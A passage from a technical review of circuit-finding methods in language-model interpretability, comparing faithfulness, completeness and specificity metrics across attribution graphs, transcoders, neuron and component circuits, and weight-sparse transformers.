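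Graph completeness also depends on how much a researcher prunes. For a prompt that the model completes with an acronym, keeping 95% of the influence produced a graph with 236 nodes and a score of 0.87, while the default of 80% produced one with 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. Comparing two graphs therefore requires their sizes as well as their scores. The set of nodes matters too, because the scores that the website Neuronpedia gives for a hand-picked subgraph, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines them, count only the features that someone has placed in a group.

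The neuron baseline in *Circuit Tracing* consists of the model's own MLP neurons, with every activation below a threshold set to zero. The paper compares whole substitutes at a range of thresholds, but its graphs use a single threshold, at which automated tests rated the neurons about as interpretable as the features of the smallest transcoders. Cross-layer transcoders beat per-layer ones on sparsity, reconstruction and interpretability, and both did much better than the neurons at any threshold.

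This test is hard for neurons because thousands of weak activations may matter together, and the baseline discards them all. Taken literally, the rule also discards every negative activation, however large. The test of 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 was easier because it replaced the other neurons with their averages instead of zero and scored only the choice between two verb forms.

Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced the poor result for neurons in Gemma 3 4B. Without their linear correction, the most active neurons left an error in the MLP output larger than the output's variance. They treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and compared replacement scores at equal numbers of active units. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of top features did not. Replacement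 scores for neurons and features are comparable only at the same number of active units, because including every neuron leaves no error and gives a score of 1.0.

### Running the substitute without its errors

A more demanding test removes the error nodes and runs the substitute on its own, recomputing attention. Errors in early layers can then grow in later ones. The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, with an average of 88 active features per token. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

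Agreement rates depend heavily on the prompts and the model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for the transcoders of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on prompts from the paper's own experiments. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded completions that were easy for their model, so this doesn't mean that the smaller model's transcoders are better.

A substitute that predicts better doesn't always give a better graph. Lindsey and colleagues trained GPT-2 transcoders further to match the model's predictions, which lowered the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20 but also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. They also added a linear shortcut around the features. This reduced the reconstruction error but gave lower replacement scores at the same level of error, possibly because the shortcut passed errors from earlier layers to later ones.

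### Interventions on the original model

None of these tests shows whether the original model computes its answer the way the graph describes. To test that, researchers change a feature's activation, insert the resulting MLP outputs into the original model and observe the effect. One example used the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the Transluce team later traced with neurons. Replacing the "Texas" features with features for California made the model answer "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a graph primarily explains the substitute, but that this kind of check is partly independent of the substitute. If the substitute misrepresented the computation, it would tend to predict effects that the original model did not show.

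An addition problem gave a more mixed result. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, normally completes 36 + 59 with 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

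The researchers keep the attention patterns fixed during these interventions, so the direct effect of one feature on the next is nearly certain to appear. Only effects further along the chain test the graph. The researchers also usually changed several features at once, often by more than simple ablation would, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. A successful intervention is therefore good evidence that a group of features matters in roughly the way the graph shows, but weak evidence for the strength of any particular edge.

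Ameisen and colleagues ran two broader tests in which they did not choose examples by their success. In the first, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. In the second, they made the same small change to the local replacement model and the original model and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

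Larger transcoders gave better predictions in the 18-layer model, but their responses to these changes were no more faithful, and on some measures were slightly less faithful. Researchers who judge a transcoder only by its predictions could therefore choose one that represents the mechanism slightly less accurately.

In a related test of single layers, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobian of a transcoder with that of the MLP block it imitates. A Jacobian describes how every output responds to a tiny change in every input. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.3. The features that closely copy single neurons reached that value alone, while all the others together reached about 0.05. The 0.3 isn't directly comparable with 0.8, because a Jacobian covers every possible direction of change, including many that may rarely occur. Still, the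 result suggests that much of what a transcoder adds to the neurons helps it reproduce the block's outputs without reproducing how the block computes them.

### The same output from a different mechanism

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares mechanistic unfaithfulness to sorting, where many different algorithms give the same result. A cross-layer transcoder has an additional way to learn a different algorithm from the original model's, because one feature can write to several layers and skip the steps in between.

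Suppose A and B in the toy network are MLP blocks in successive layers. A single feature could read s, write 2s as A's output and write s as B's. It would reproduce both blocks exactly on the clean and corrupted inputs, so it would need no error nodes and would score 100% on replacement and graph completeness. But it would miss the edge from A to B. If we set A to 0 on the clean input, B rises to 2 in the original network and the output is 2. In the substitute, B stays at 1 and the output is 1. Training would still favour the single feature, because an accurate account needs two active features and so incurs a larger penalty.

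*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this problem in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoders replaced multi-step circuits with sums of one-step circuits that matched the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible case in their own model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapses into features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model builds up the signal layer by layer, the shorter graph omits those steps.

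As with RelP, freezing attention hides why a head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Their graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not how the model located it. This omission doesn't lower the replacement score, because frozen attention produces no error nodes.

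### What can stand beside a faithfulness score

Most of the published numbers for attribution graphs answer a different question from ablation-based faithfulness.

| Measurement | What the researchers run | Result | Comparable with ablation-based faithfulness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the local replacement model | the substitute with error nodes | exact match | no, the match is guaranteed |
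| Replacement score | nothing further; they calculate it from the graph | 0.61 and 0.37 on one prompt | no |
| Graph completeness | nothing further; they calculate it from the graph | 0.80 and 0.78 on one prompt | no |
| Same next token | the substitute without error nodes | 50% of prompts | only loosely |
| Graph influence against ablation effects | the original model | rank correlation of 0.72 | no, it tests predicted effects between features |
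| Response to a small change | both models | cosine similarity of about 0.8 | no, it compares the two models' responses |

The 50% agreement is the closest to a faithfulness score, because running the substitute without its errors amounts to ablating every MLP error node while keeping every feature. But it tests the whole transcoder rather than the few dozen features in a pruned graph, and it counts matching predictions on varied text, whereas faithfulness measures how much of a task score remains. A substitute could often fail to match the exact next word and still strongly prefer "are" to "is" after a plural subject.

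To get a comparable score for a pruned graph, researchers would have to keep its features, replace all other features and the error nodes with their averages, and measure the remaining logit difference. They would also have to let the attention patterns change, as in an ordinary ablation test. The faithfulness scores in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* come from ablations in the original Llama model, so they are comparable with scores for autoencoder circuits tested in the same way.

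## Heads, neurons and features compared on six tasks

Most of the comparisons so far changed something besides the unit, such as the model, the attribution method or the type of ablation. Li and Subramani kept these fixed and ran one procedure on components and MLP neurons in five models, and on autoencoder features in one of them. They measured consistency and specificity, which faithfulness does not cover. A circuit is consistent if the same units matter on different examples of a task, and specific if those units matter more for that task than for others. Component circuits were consistent but hardly specific, while neuron circuits were specific but inconsistent.

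### The procedure

The six tasks are two-digit addition, true-or-false logic (Boolean Logic), IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt (CopyColors), and the easy and challenge sets of the ARC science questions. The models are Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each in base and instruction-tuned versions, and Qwen3-4B.

For each of 1,000 training examples, the researchers scored every unit and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the units that made the top 10% on at least half of the examples. The researchers then set these units to zero and measured the model's accuracy on 200 test examples. They ran this procedure twice, once with EAP-IG and once with RelP, the attribution method from the Llama 3.1 experiments.

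They report three measures:

- **Reuse** is the average share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. At 100%, every example would rely on the same units.
- **Necessity** is the extra accuracy the model loses when the researchers ablate the task's circuit instead of a random set of the same size, divided by the model's normal accuracy.
- **The specificity gap** is the accuracy a task loses when the researchers ablate its own circuit, minus the average it loses when they ablate the circuit of another task.

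If Δ(A, B) is the accuracy lost on task A when the researchers ablate task B's circuit, the last two measures are

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{random}} - \text{acc}_{\text{circuit}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{full}}} \qquad\qquad \text{gap}(A) = \Delta(A,A) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta(A,B)$$

Suppose a model gets 80% of additions right. Its accuracy falls to 10% without its addition circuit, to 60% without a random set of the same size, and to 50% on average without another task's circuit. Necessity is then (60 − 10)/80, or about 0.63. The specificity gap is the 70-point drop without the addition circuit minus the average 30-point drop without another task's circuit, or 40 points.

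The top 10% is a very different amount of the model for each unit. These are the numbers for Gemma-2-2B under EAP-IG.

| Unit | Units scored | Top 10% on one example | Average task circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 234 | 24 | about 23 |
| MLP neuron | 239,616 | about 24,000 | about 2,200 |
| Feature | 10,700–31,100 per example | 1,070–3,110 | 226 |

Nearly all the components in these circuits are MLP blocks. Each of the six task circuits contains between 19 and 24 of the model's 26 blocks, so ablating an average component circuit switches off about 200,000 neurons, or 83% of the total, as well as one or two heads. Ablating an average neuron circuit switches off 0.9% of the neurons.

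### Consistent components, specific neurons

| Measure | Components | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Mean necessity, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Mean specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Mean necessity, RelP | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Under EAP-IG, component and neuron circuits are about equally necessary, but they differ greatly in how specific they are to a task and how consistent they are across examples. Ablating a task's own component circuit harms that task barely more than ablating another task's component circuit. With neuron circuits, ablating the task's own does much more harm than ablating another's, but only a small share of the neurons that matter on one example also matter on most others.

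These results also hold when activations are replaced with their averages over corrupted inputs instead of zeros. The EAP-IG gap was then 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons. Under zero ablation, the neuron gap was positive in all five models, ranging from 19.9 points in the base Llama model to 43.5 in Qwen3-4B.

The necessity scores are harder to interpret for components than for neurons. Li and Subramani give each random set as many heads and MLP blocks as the circuit has. A circuit with 24 of Gemma's 26 MLP blocks leaves only two outside it, so the random set must either overlap heavily with the circuit or contain fewer blocks. Overlap would understate the circuit's necessity, and a smaller random set would overstate it.

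### Features behave like neurons

Li and Subramani tested features in only one model, Gemma-2-2B. In that model, the specificity gap as a share of normal accuracy was 28.3% for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. The feature and neuron gaps differed by at most 8 points on any single task.

Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, but most of this difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Components had much higher reuse, at least 91% on every task. Autoencoders with four times as many features did not raise reuse on any of the three tasks tested.

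Feature circuits had about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits, with similar necessity and specificity. This count excludes the autoencoders' errors, which stayed in place throughout. The two kinds of circuit also don't cover the same parts of the model, because the features describe the residual stream, which carries the output of attention heads as well as MLP blocks.

Boolean Logic and IOI are exceptions. In Gemma-2-2B, both had near-zero necessity and no specificity gap with any of the three units. The Boolean Logic result is easy to explain, because the model answers only 51% of the true-or-false questions correctly, which is barely better than guessing.

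The model answers every IOI example correctly, and it still did so after the researchers ablated all 256 features in the task's circuit. When they instead ablated the top 10% of features for each example, the log-probability of the correct name fell by at least 12, which makes the name more than 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the 256 shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example.

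The IOI result shows a weakness in how the study defines a circuit. A feature that responds to "Mary" can be essential in sentences about Mary and still appear in far fewer than half of the examples, so the definition excludes it. An attention head that copies any name appears in every example. Low reuse is therefore partly to be expected when small units represent particular words, and it doesn't mean the model solves each example by a different method.

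### The same MLP blocks in every circuit

Component circuits are not task-specific because circuits for different tasks share many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them are MLP blocks. The addition circuit contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, so ablating it also removes every MLP block that the other five tasks rely on.

Some of this overlap is unavoidable when a model has few blocks. Two circuits that each contain 21 of Gemma's 26 blocks must share at least 16. In the two Gemma models, the components shared by two tasks' circuits made up 62% to 100% of the components in both circuits combined, but this is weak evidence about how those models perform the tasks.

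The overlap is more informative in Llama-3.2-3B, whose circuits each contain between about 16 and 28 MLP blocks. Fourteen blocks appear in all six circuits, but only about three would if the same number of blocks were chosen at random for each task. Some blocks evidently score highly whatever the task.

By contrast, neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlap. No two circuits shared more than 19% of either one's neurons, except those for the two ARC tasks, which shared 35% to 56%. When two tasks rely on different neurons in the same MLP block, both of their component circuits include the block, and ablating it disables both tasks.

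### Unit or amount removed?

Circuit size may explain part of the contrast between components and neurons. A model that has lost 83% of its MLP neurons will probably fail at any task, whichever task's circuit is ablated, and no specificity gap can appear when every ablation removes nearly all of the accuracy. In an earlier version of their paper, which tested only components and used the basic gradient estimate, Li and Subramani found that ablating the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B lowered accuracy on addition by 99%. Ablating another task's circuit lowered it by the same amount on average.

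Results at different circuit sizes support this explanation. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. Keeping the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10% reduced the neuron gap under EAP-IG from 29.4 to 18.1 points. Specificity therefore depends on how much of the model the researchers remove as well as on the unit.

A fairer comparison would remove similar amounts of the model for each type of unit, but this is difficult with whole blocks because a single MLP block in Gemma-2-2B has four times as many neurons as the average neuron circuit.

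The size of neuron circuits also varies between tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, the CopyColors circuit has about 6,900 neurons, while the other tasks' circuits average about 1,200, so part of the specificity gap for CopyColors could come from removing more neurons. Size can't explain the gap for the ARC challenge set. Its circuit has only about 170 neurons, yet ablating it damages that task more than ablating the other tasks' circuits, which are 15 times as large on average.

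### Hidden differences, shared machinery or noisy scores

Tasks may use different mechanisms that components are too coarse to separate. The neuron results support this interpretation, with the caveat about size. In the earlier version of the paper, Li and Subramani also found that some components were task-specific when they left the shared ones in place. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating only the components that addition did not share with another task lowered accuracy by about 83 points on addition and about 18 on other tasks. The difference was much smaller for the ARC tasks and CopyColors.

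Another possible reason for the overlap between component circuits is that models reuse general mechanisms across tasks. The three attention heads common to all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B give mixed evidence for this. One puts 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. Another attends to the content that each task depends on, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in IOI. This second head may well perform the same operation in several tasks. If it does, those tasks share part of a mechanism, and a finer unit would not remove the overlap.

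However, high reuse is not evidence of a working mechanism. The researchers followed component circuits through the training of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, counting only components that appeared in at least 95% of examples. Reuse was highest early in training, at 44% to 67%, then fell to 26% or less. Yet for most of training, the model did little better than guessing on addition, ARC and CopyColors. The same components can evidently score highly across examples before the model has learned the task.

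The attribution scores may also be unreliable. For the same model and task, the components chosen by both EAP-IG and RelP make up on average only 23% of those chosen by either. The average overlap between different tasks under EAP-IG alone is higher, at 36% to 80% depending on the model and circuit size. Changing the attribution method therefore tends to alter a component circuit more than changing the task does.

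In the two Gemma models, heads made up a much larger share of RelP's component circuits than of EAP-IG's. In Gemma-2-2B, the share was 39% to 81% for RelP and at most 17% for EAP-IG. RelP's component circuits did little more harm than random sets, but they had specificity gaps of about 13 points in both Gemma models. For those two models, the finding that component circuits lack specificity therefore depends partly on the attribution method. In the Llama and Qwen models, the gap was close to zero with both methods.

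The specificity of neuron circuits is much more robust. The two methods agree on even fewer neurons than components, yet they give similar gaps. Random errors in the scores could not produce a gap of nearly 30 points, since they would make removing a task's own circuit no more harmful than removing another task's. They could explain some of the low reuse, because noisy scores would put different neurons in the top 10% on each example.

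### Overlap in earlier studies

Earlier researchers also found more overlap between tasks with coarse units than with fine ones. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared GPT-2 Medium's circuits for IOI and for a task that asks for an object's colour. The two circuits shared 25 of the 32 attention heads found in either. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle compared several tasks in GPT-2 small by component and by edge, and later studied ten tasks in five larger models in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). At the finest level, *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) compared circuits that each contained 5% of a model's weights.

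| Study | Model | Unit | Overlap between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium | heads | 78% (one pair of tasks) |
| Hanna and colleagues | GPT-2 small | components | at least about 25% |
| Hanna and colleagues | GPT-2 small | edges | often 5–15% |
| Hanna and colleagues | five models | edges | median 11% |
| *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* | one model | weights | 13–18%, against 5% by chance |

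The percentages for weights are shares of one circuit, while the others are shares of all the units in either circuit. Only the two rows for GPT-2 small compare different units on the same model and tasks.

Merullo and colleagues interpret their result as evidence of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani are sceptical because they found comparable overlap between tasks as different as addition and science questions, which they attribute to shared MLP blocks. But the circuits in GPT-2 Medium contain no MLP blocks, so shared blocks can't explain why 25 heads were the same. Merullo and colleagues also supported their interpretation by adjusting four heads so that the colour circuit worked more like the IOI circuit, which raised the model's accuracy on colours from 49.6% to 93.7%.

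The later study by Hanna's group supports the explanation based on MLP blocks in larger models. Every MLP block appeared in every task's edge circuit, and nearly all the edges common to all the circuits connected two MLP blocks. Yet the median overlap in edges was only 11%, so the tasks seem to use the same blocks but mostly different connections. Removing the edges common to all tasks at least halved the circuits but lowered the median overlap only to 10%.

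### Removing a circuit and running it alone

Li and Subramani test only what is left of the model after removing a circuit. None of their scores measures faithfulness, which requires running the circuit by itself. Their necessity score is closer to completeness, and a circuit could score high on it but still be unable to do the task alone.

*CircuitKIT* (2026) compares component and neuron circuits in a small test on one behaviour. EAP-IG selected the circuits, each of which kept 70% of its units, with everything else set to zero. The component circuit scored 0.35 and the neuron circuit 0.24, on a scale where 0 matches the model's score on the corrupted input. With the basic gradient estimate, the scores were 0.22 and −0.35, so the poorer attribution method lowered the neuron circuit's score more. The gap between the two EAP-IG circuits appeared only under zero ablation, as both scored 1.00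 in a patching test.

Ablating a circuit and running it alone can also give opposite impressions of how similar two tasks are. Suppose task A needs a shared MLP block and head 1, while task B needs the same block and head 2. Ablating A's circuit removes the block, so the model fails at both tasks and the circuit looks unspecific. Running A's circuit alone on task B leaves out head 2, so the model fails at B and the circuit looks specific to A. Both results are correct, because the tasks share one essential part and differ in another.

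This may be why Hanna and colleagues found clearer differences between component circuits than Li and Subramani did. For each task, Hanna's team chose the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance, then ran that circuit alone on the other tasks. Five tasks tested linguistic form, such as agreement, and five tested other abilities, such as tracking objects or recalling capitals. Circuits for linguistic form did better on other tasks of that kind than on the rest.

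This pattern was weak with edge circuits. The median faithfulness was 0.11 between two tasks of linguistic form, 0.14 between two of the other tasks, and 0.01 or 0.05 between the groups, depending on the direction. The pattern was clearer with components and hidden-vector coordinates, where the tasks of linguistic form grouped together completely. The component circuits contained about a quarter of the model's components, so even large circuits of coarse units can reveal differences between tasks when researchers run them alone.

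Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found a similar separation with edges in five models, two of which Li and Subramani also used. Circuits for arithmetic and for grammar shared few edges and rarely performed each other's tasks. Circuits for the same calculation were relatively similar whether it was written in numerals or in words. Spelling out an expression, however, used a rather different circuit from calculating its value. The wording of the prompt therefore cannot explain the separation.

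Overlap does not reliably predict whether one task's circuit can do another task. Hanna and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's circuit for naming the country of a capital city with its circuit for naming the category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds. Their components overlapped by 58%. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot reflect this difference, whatever the unit.

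## Circuits counted in single weights

Nearly every weight in an ordinary language model is nonzero, so even a small set of neurons has a huge number of connections. For example, the Llama circuit in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* has about 200 neurons, each with 12,288 weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, which let them draw circuits whose edges are single weights.

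### Nodes and edges in a sparse model

The researchers trained the models to predict Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

A node in these circuits is one of four things:

- an MLP neuron
- an attention channel, which is one dimension of a head's query, key or value
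- a read, which is the number a block takes from one coordinate of the residual stream (a residual channel)
- a write, which is the number a block adds to one residual channel.

An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. The smallest possible MLP circuit, in which one neuron reads from one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges. The circuits of Bhaskar and colleagues leave out more than 99.96% of a model's edges, but each edge there joins two whole components and so is a much larger unit than a single weight.

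### Pruning to a fixed loss

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they trained one mask per node. If the mask is open, the node works normally. If it is closed, the node stays frozen at its average over the training text, for every prompt and every token. Training minimises

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda k$$

where k is the number of open nodes and λ is the price of each one. A mask that is either open or closed has no useful gradient, so the researchers substitute the gradient of a smooth curve. Afterwards they adjust k until the task loss is exactly 0.15.

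The task loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the circuit assigns to the right answer. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86%. Guessing between two answers gives a loss of 0.69.

This form of mean ablation removes more information than ablating with the template averages that Wang and colleagues used for IOI. An average over general Python code doesn't even preserve the fact that a string is open, so the circuit has to supply it. Gao and colleagues also tried patching in activations from the other prompt of a pair. This made good scores easier to get, but the circuits were incomplete. For instance, if both prompts contain the same variable name, patching can't detect the nodes that copy it.

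The sizes also depend on how thoroughly one searches for good pruning settings. The researchers retuned these settings for every model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time, and the early runs generally gave poor results.

### Closing a string

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The breakdown below is a reconstruction from the paper's diagram and counting rules, and it matches both totals.

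| Step | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| The first MLP block reads two residual channels that carry the opening mark | 2 | 0 |
| One neuron detects double marks and another detects single marks | 2 | 2 |
| Both neurons write to two channels, "any mark" and "which mark" | 2 | 4 |
| An attention block ten layers later reads those two channels | 2 | 0 |
| "Any mark" feeds a key and "which mark" feeds a value; the query is constant | 3 | 2 |
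| The head writes the value to a channel that determines the closing mark | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 9 |

Suppose the double-mark and single-mark detectors output D and S, each 0 or 1. The "any mark" channel holds D + S, which is 1 for either kind of mark. The "which mark" channel holds D − S, which is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one. At the end of the string, the head attends to the token where the "any mark" channel is high and copies that token's "which mark" value. The circuit has no edge between a write to a channel and a later read of it, because the residual stream carries the number forward without a weight.

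The two neurons, the query-key pair and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. In a dense model with 2,048 residual channels, the width of most models in the study, the same four parts would have 16,384 edges. A person could inspect all 41 edges without first choosing a task. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) pursues this idea by trying to explain single weights across the whole training distribution.

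The string circuit is atypical. Gao and colleagues chose it because it looked simple, and they removed leftover nodes by hand as part of the roughly one day they spent on each circuit they interpreted. In their scaling experiments, automatically pruned circuits averaged roughly 500 to 4,000 edges.

A second circuit, which counts how deeply lists are nested, is messier. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the published description omits another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with 1,217 more edges. The circuit is still useful for predicting failures. It measures depth by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal. The unpruned model does fail on long nested lists, as do dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than a low loss on the task, because it tests the whole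 model on prompts the researchers had not used for pruning.

### Sixteen times fewer edges

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicts code about equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's at any given target loss.

Matching the models on pretraining loss is a sensible control, since a weaker model might have smaller circuits simply because it computes less. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule and normally compares circuits only if the unpruned models' losses differ by at most 0.001.

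But the masks remove only nodes, so every nonzero weight between two surviving nodes counts as an edge. In a dense model that means every weight, including those that contribute nothing. The 12 nodes of the string circuit would have 15 edges in a dense model instead of 9, even if the other six weights were negligible. The effect is much larger in bigger circuits. An MLP circuit with 100 reads, 100 neurons and 100 writes has 20,000 edges in a dense model. If only one in 16 of those weights is nonzero, the same nodes have 1,250 edges, which would account for the whole 16-fold difference.

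In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Siyu Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of a trained image classifier's weights, retrained it briefly, and looked for the circuit behind each of 100 classes. All the circuits reproduced their own model's decisions equally well.

| Weights removed | Circuit size in weights | Circuit size in nodes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 22.8% of the model's weights | 15.0% |
| 70% | about 3 times fewer | 15.6–15.8% |
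| 90% | about 9 times fewer | 15.8–15.9% |

As weights were removed from the finished model, its circuits lost weights at almost the same rate and needed slightly more nodes than before. However, Zhang suggests that a model trained with few weights throughout may organise its computation around that restriction.

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) supports that suggestion with a replication on language. It trained similar models on simple stories and counted nodes, which avoids the problem with dense weights. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of them did, and the reduction was smaller. Sparse training therefore seems to simplify some circuits, but the 16-fold figure isn't a reliable measure of how much. Pruning single edges from the dense circuits as well, down to the same loss, would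 give a fairer figure. Gao and colleagues say they would prefer to prune edges directly, but chose nodes because the computation is simpler.

Counting only nodes has the opposite weakness. Yan and colleagues point out that standard matrix factorisations can describe a computation with a few units, each of which still connects to almost everything. In GPT-2 small, one such unit in an MLP matrix would have up to 3,840 edges. Their method approximates each matrix of an ordinary model by the product of two sparse matrices, so each unit has few connections. At the same loss, it needed fewer units and edges than the methods they compared it with.

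### What a fixed loss gains and loses

Two circuits that reach the same target loss do the task equally well, so they can be compared by size alone. This avoids having to decide whether a small circuit with 80% faithfulness is better than a larger one with 90%. Using a target loss also avoids dividing by the full model's score, which can produce very large percentages when that score is close to zero.

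The cost is that the target says nothing about how well the full model does. Suppose a model gives the right one of two answers the same probability on every example, and an empty circuit has a logit difference of zero. A circuit with a loss of 0.15 has a logit difference of 1.8. The same circuit could then have very different faithfulness scores:

| Full model's probability of the right answer | Full model's logit difference | Faithfulness of the circuit |
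|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 | 40% |
| 87% | 1.9 | 96% |
| 80% | 1.4 | 131% |

Gao and colleagues also rescale and shift the pruned model's logits to correct its confidence, and they are unsure whether this is principled. The rescaling can hide a weak circuit. If a circuit's logit for the right answer is only 0.5 higher than its logit for the wrong one on every example, its loss is 0.47. Multiplying the logits by four lowers the loss to 0.13, although the circuit still produces only a small part of the full model's preference for the right answer.

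Drori found more serious failures. In one test, the word scored as correct was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with a loss below 0.05. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Searching over so many combinations of nodes can evidently produce a circuit for a behaviour that the model doesn't have.

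In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned only on sentences with one man and one woman, where picking the opposite of the second person's gender also works. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a loss below 0.15, but many of those 77 circuits almost always failed when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right word an average probability of 81% on those sentences, so it can't have been relying on that shortcut.

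Normalisation explains part of the problem, because it amplifies whatever is left after pruning. When Drori held the normalisation factors at their original values, circuits became much larger at the same loss. Siyu Zhang limited this amplification when testing the image classifiers. Without the limit, circuits from the unpruned and 70%-pruned models lost much more fidelity than those from the 90%-pruned models. This difference can make pruned circuits look smaller than they are.

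Drori used zero ablation for most of these tests because it usually gave much smaller circuits, but later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful. So the failures may be milder in the original study. Gao and colleagues also checked that deleting a circuit from the full model badly damages the model's performance. This check rules out circuits made of irrelevant nodes, but not circuits whose nodes play a different role once the rest of the model is removed.

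### Twelve neurons and their backups

The *Sparse Transformer* study of October 2026 returned to a faithfulness ratio, using a model with dense weights but sparse activations. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block can be active on a given token. The model is designed as a testbed for methods such as autoencoders, because the units they are supposed to recover are already known. For one MLP block, transcoder features matched the true output directions of the neurons with an average cosine similarity of 0.71, against 0.46 for autoencoder features.

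The next circuit search used 16 prompts from children's stories, with one circuit per prompt. Faithfulness here is the probability of the predicted word when all neurons outside the circuit are set to zero, divided by its normal probability. Completeness is the same ratio when the neurons in the circuit are set to zero instead. The circuits for 15 prompts reached 95% faithfulness within the limit of 50 neurons, with a median size of 12 neurons.

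| Predicted word | Neurons | Faithfulness | Completeness (ideal 0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| door | 49 | 95% | 2% |
| table | 19 | 96% | 1% |
| eat | 11 | 96% | 20% |
| read | 10 | 96% | 60% |
| mirror | 3 | 96% | 91% |

The "mirror" circuit has the best faithfulness and size scores of these, but the model barely depends on it. With its three neurons removed, "mirror" keeps 91% of its original probability, and removing circuits of up to 50 neurons never brought that figure below 20%. The authors attribute this to redundant pathways. The 19-neuron circuit for "table" scores far better on completeness.

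A ratio of probabilities is also a lenient measure when the model is very confident. The model normally gives "mirror" a probability of 99.9%, and the three neurons alone give it 96%. In log-odds, which are closer to a logit difference, the value falls from 6.9 to 3.2, for a score of 46%.

Twelve neurons is also a larger share of the model than it seems. The model has 40,960 neurons, but at most 40 are active on each token, so a ten-token prompt normally uses no more than 400. Zeroing a neuron that is already inactive changes nothing. The 40 attention heads also keep running but don't count towards the circuit's size.

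### Why these sizes don't compare with heads or features

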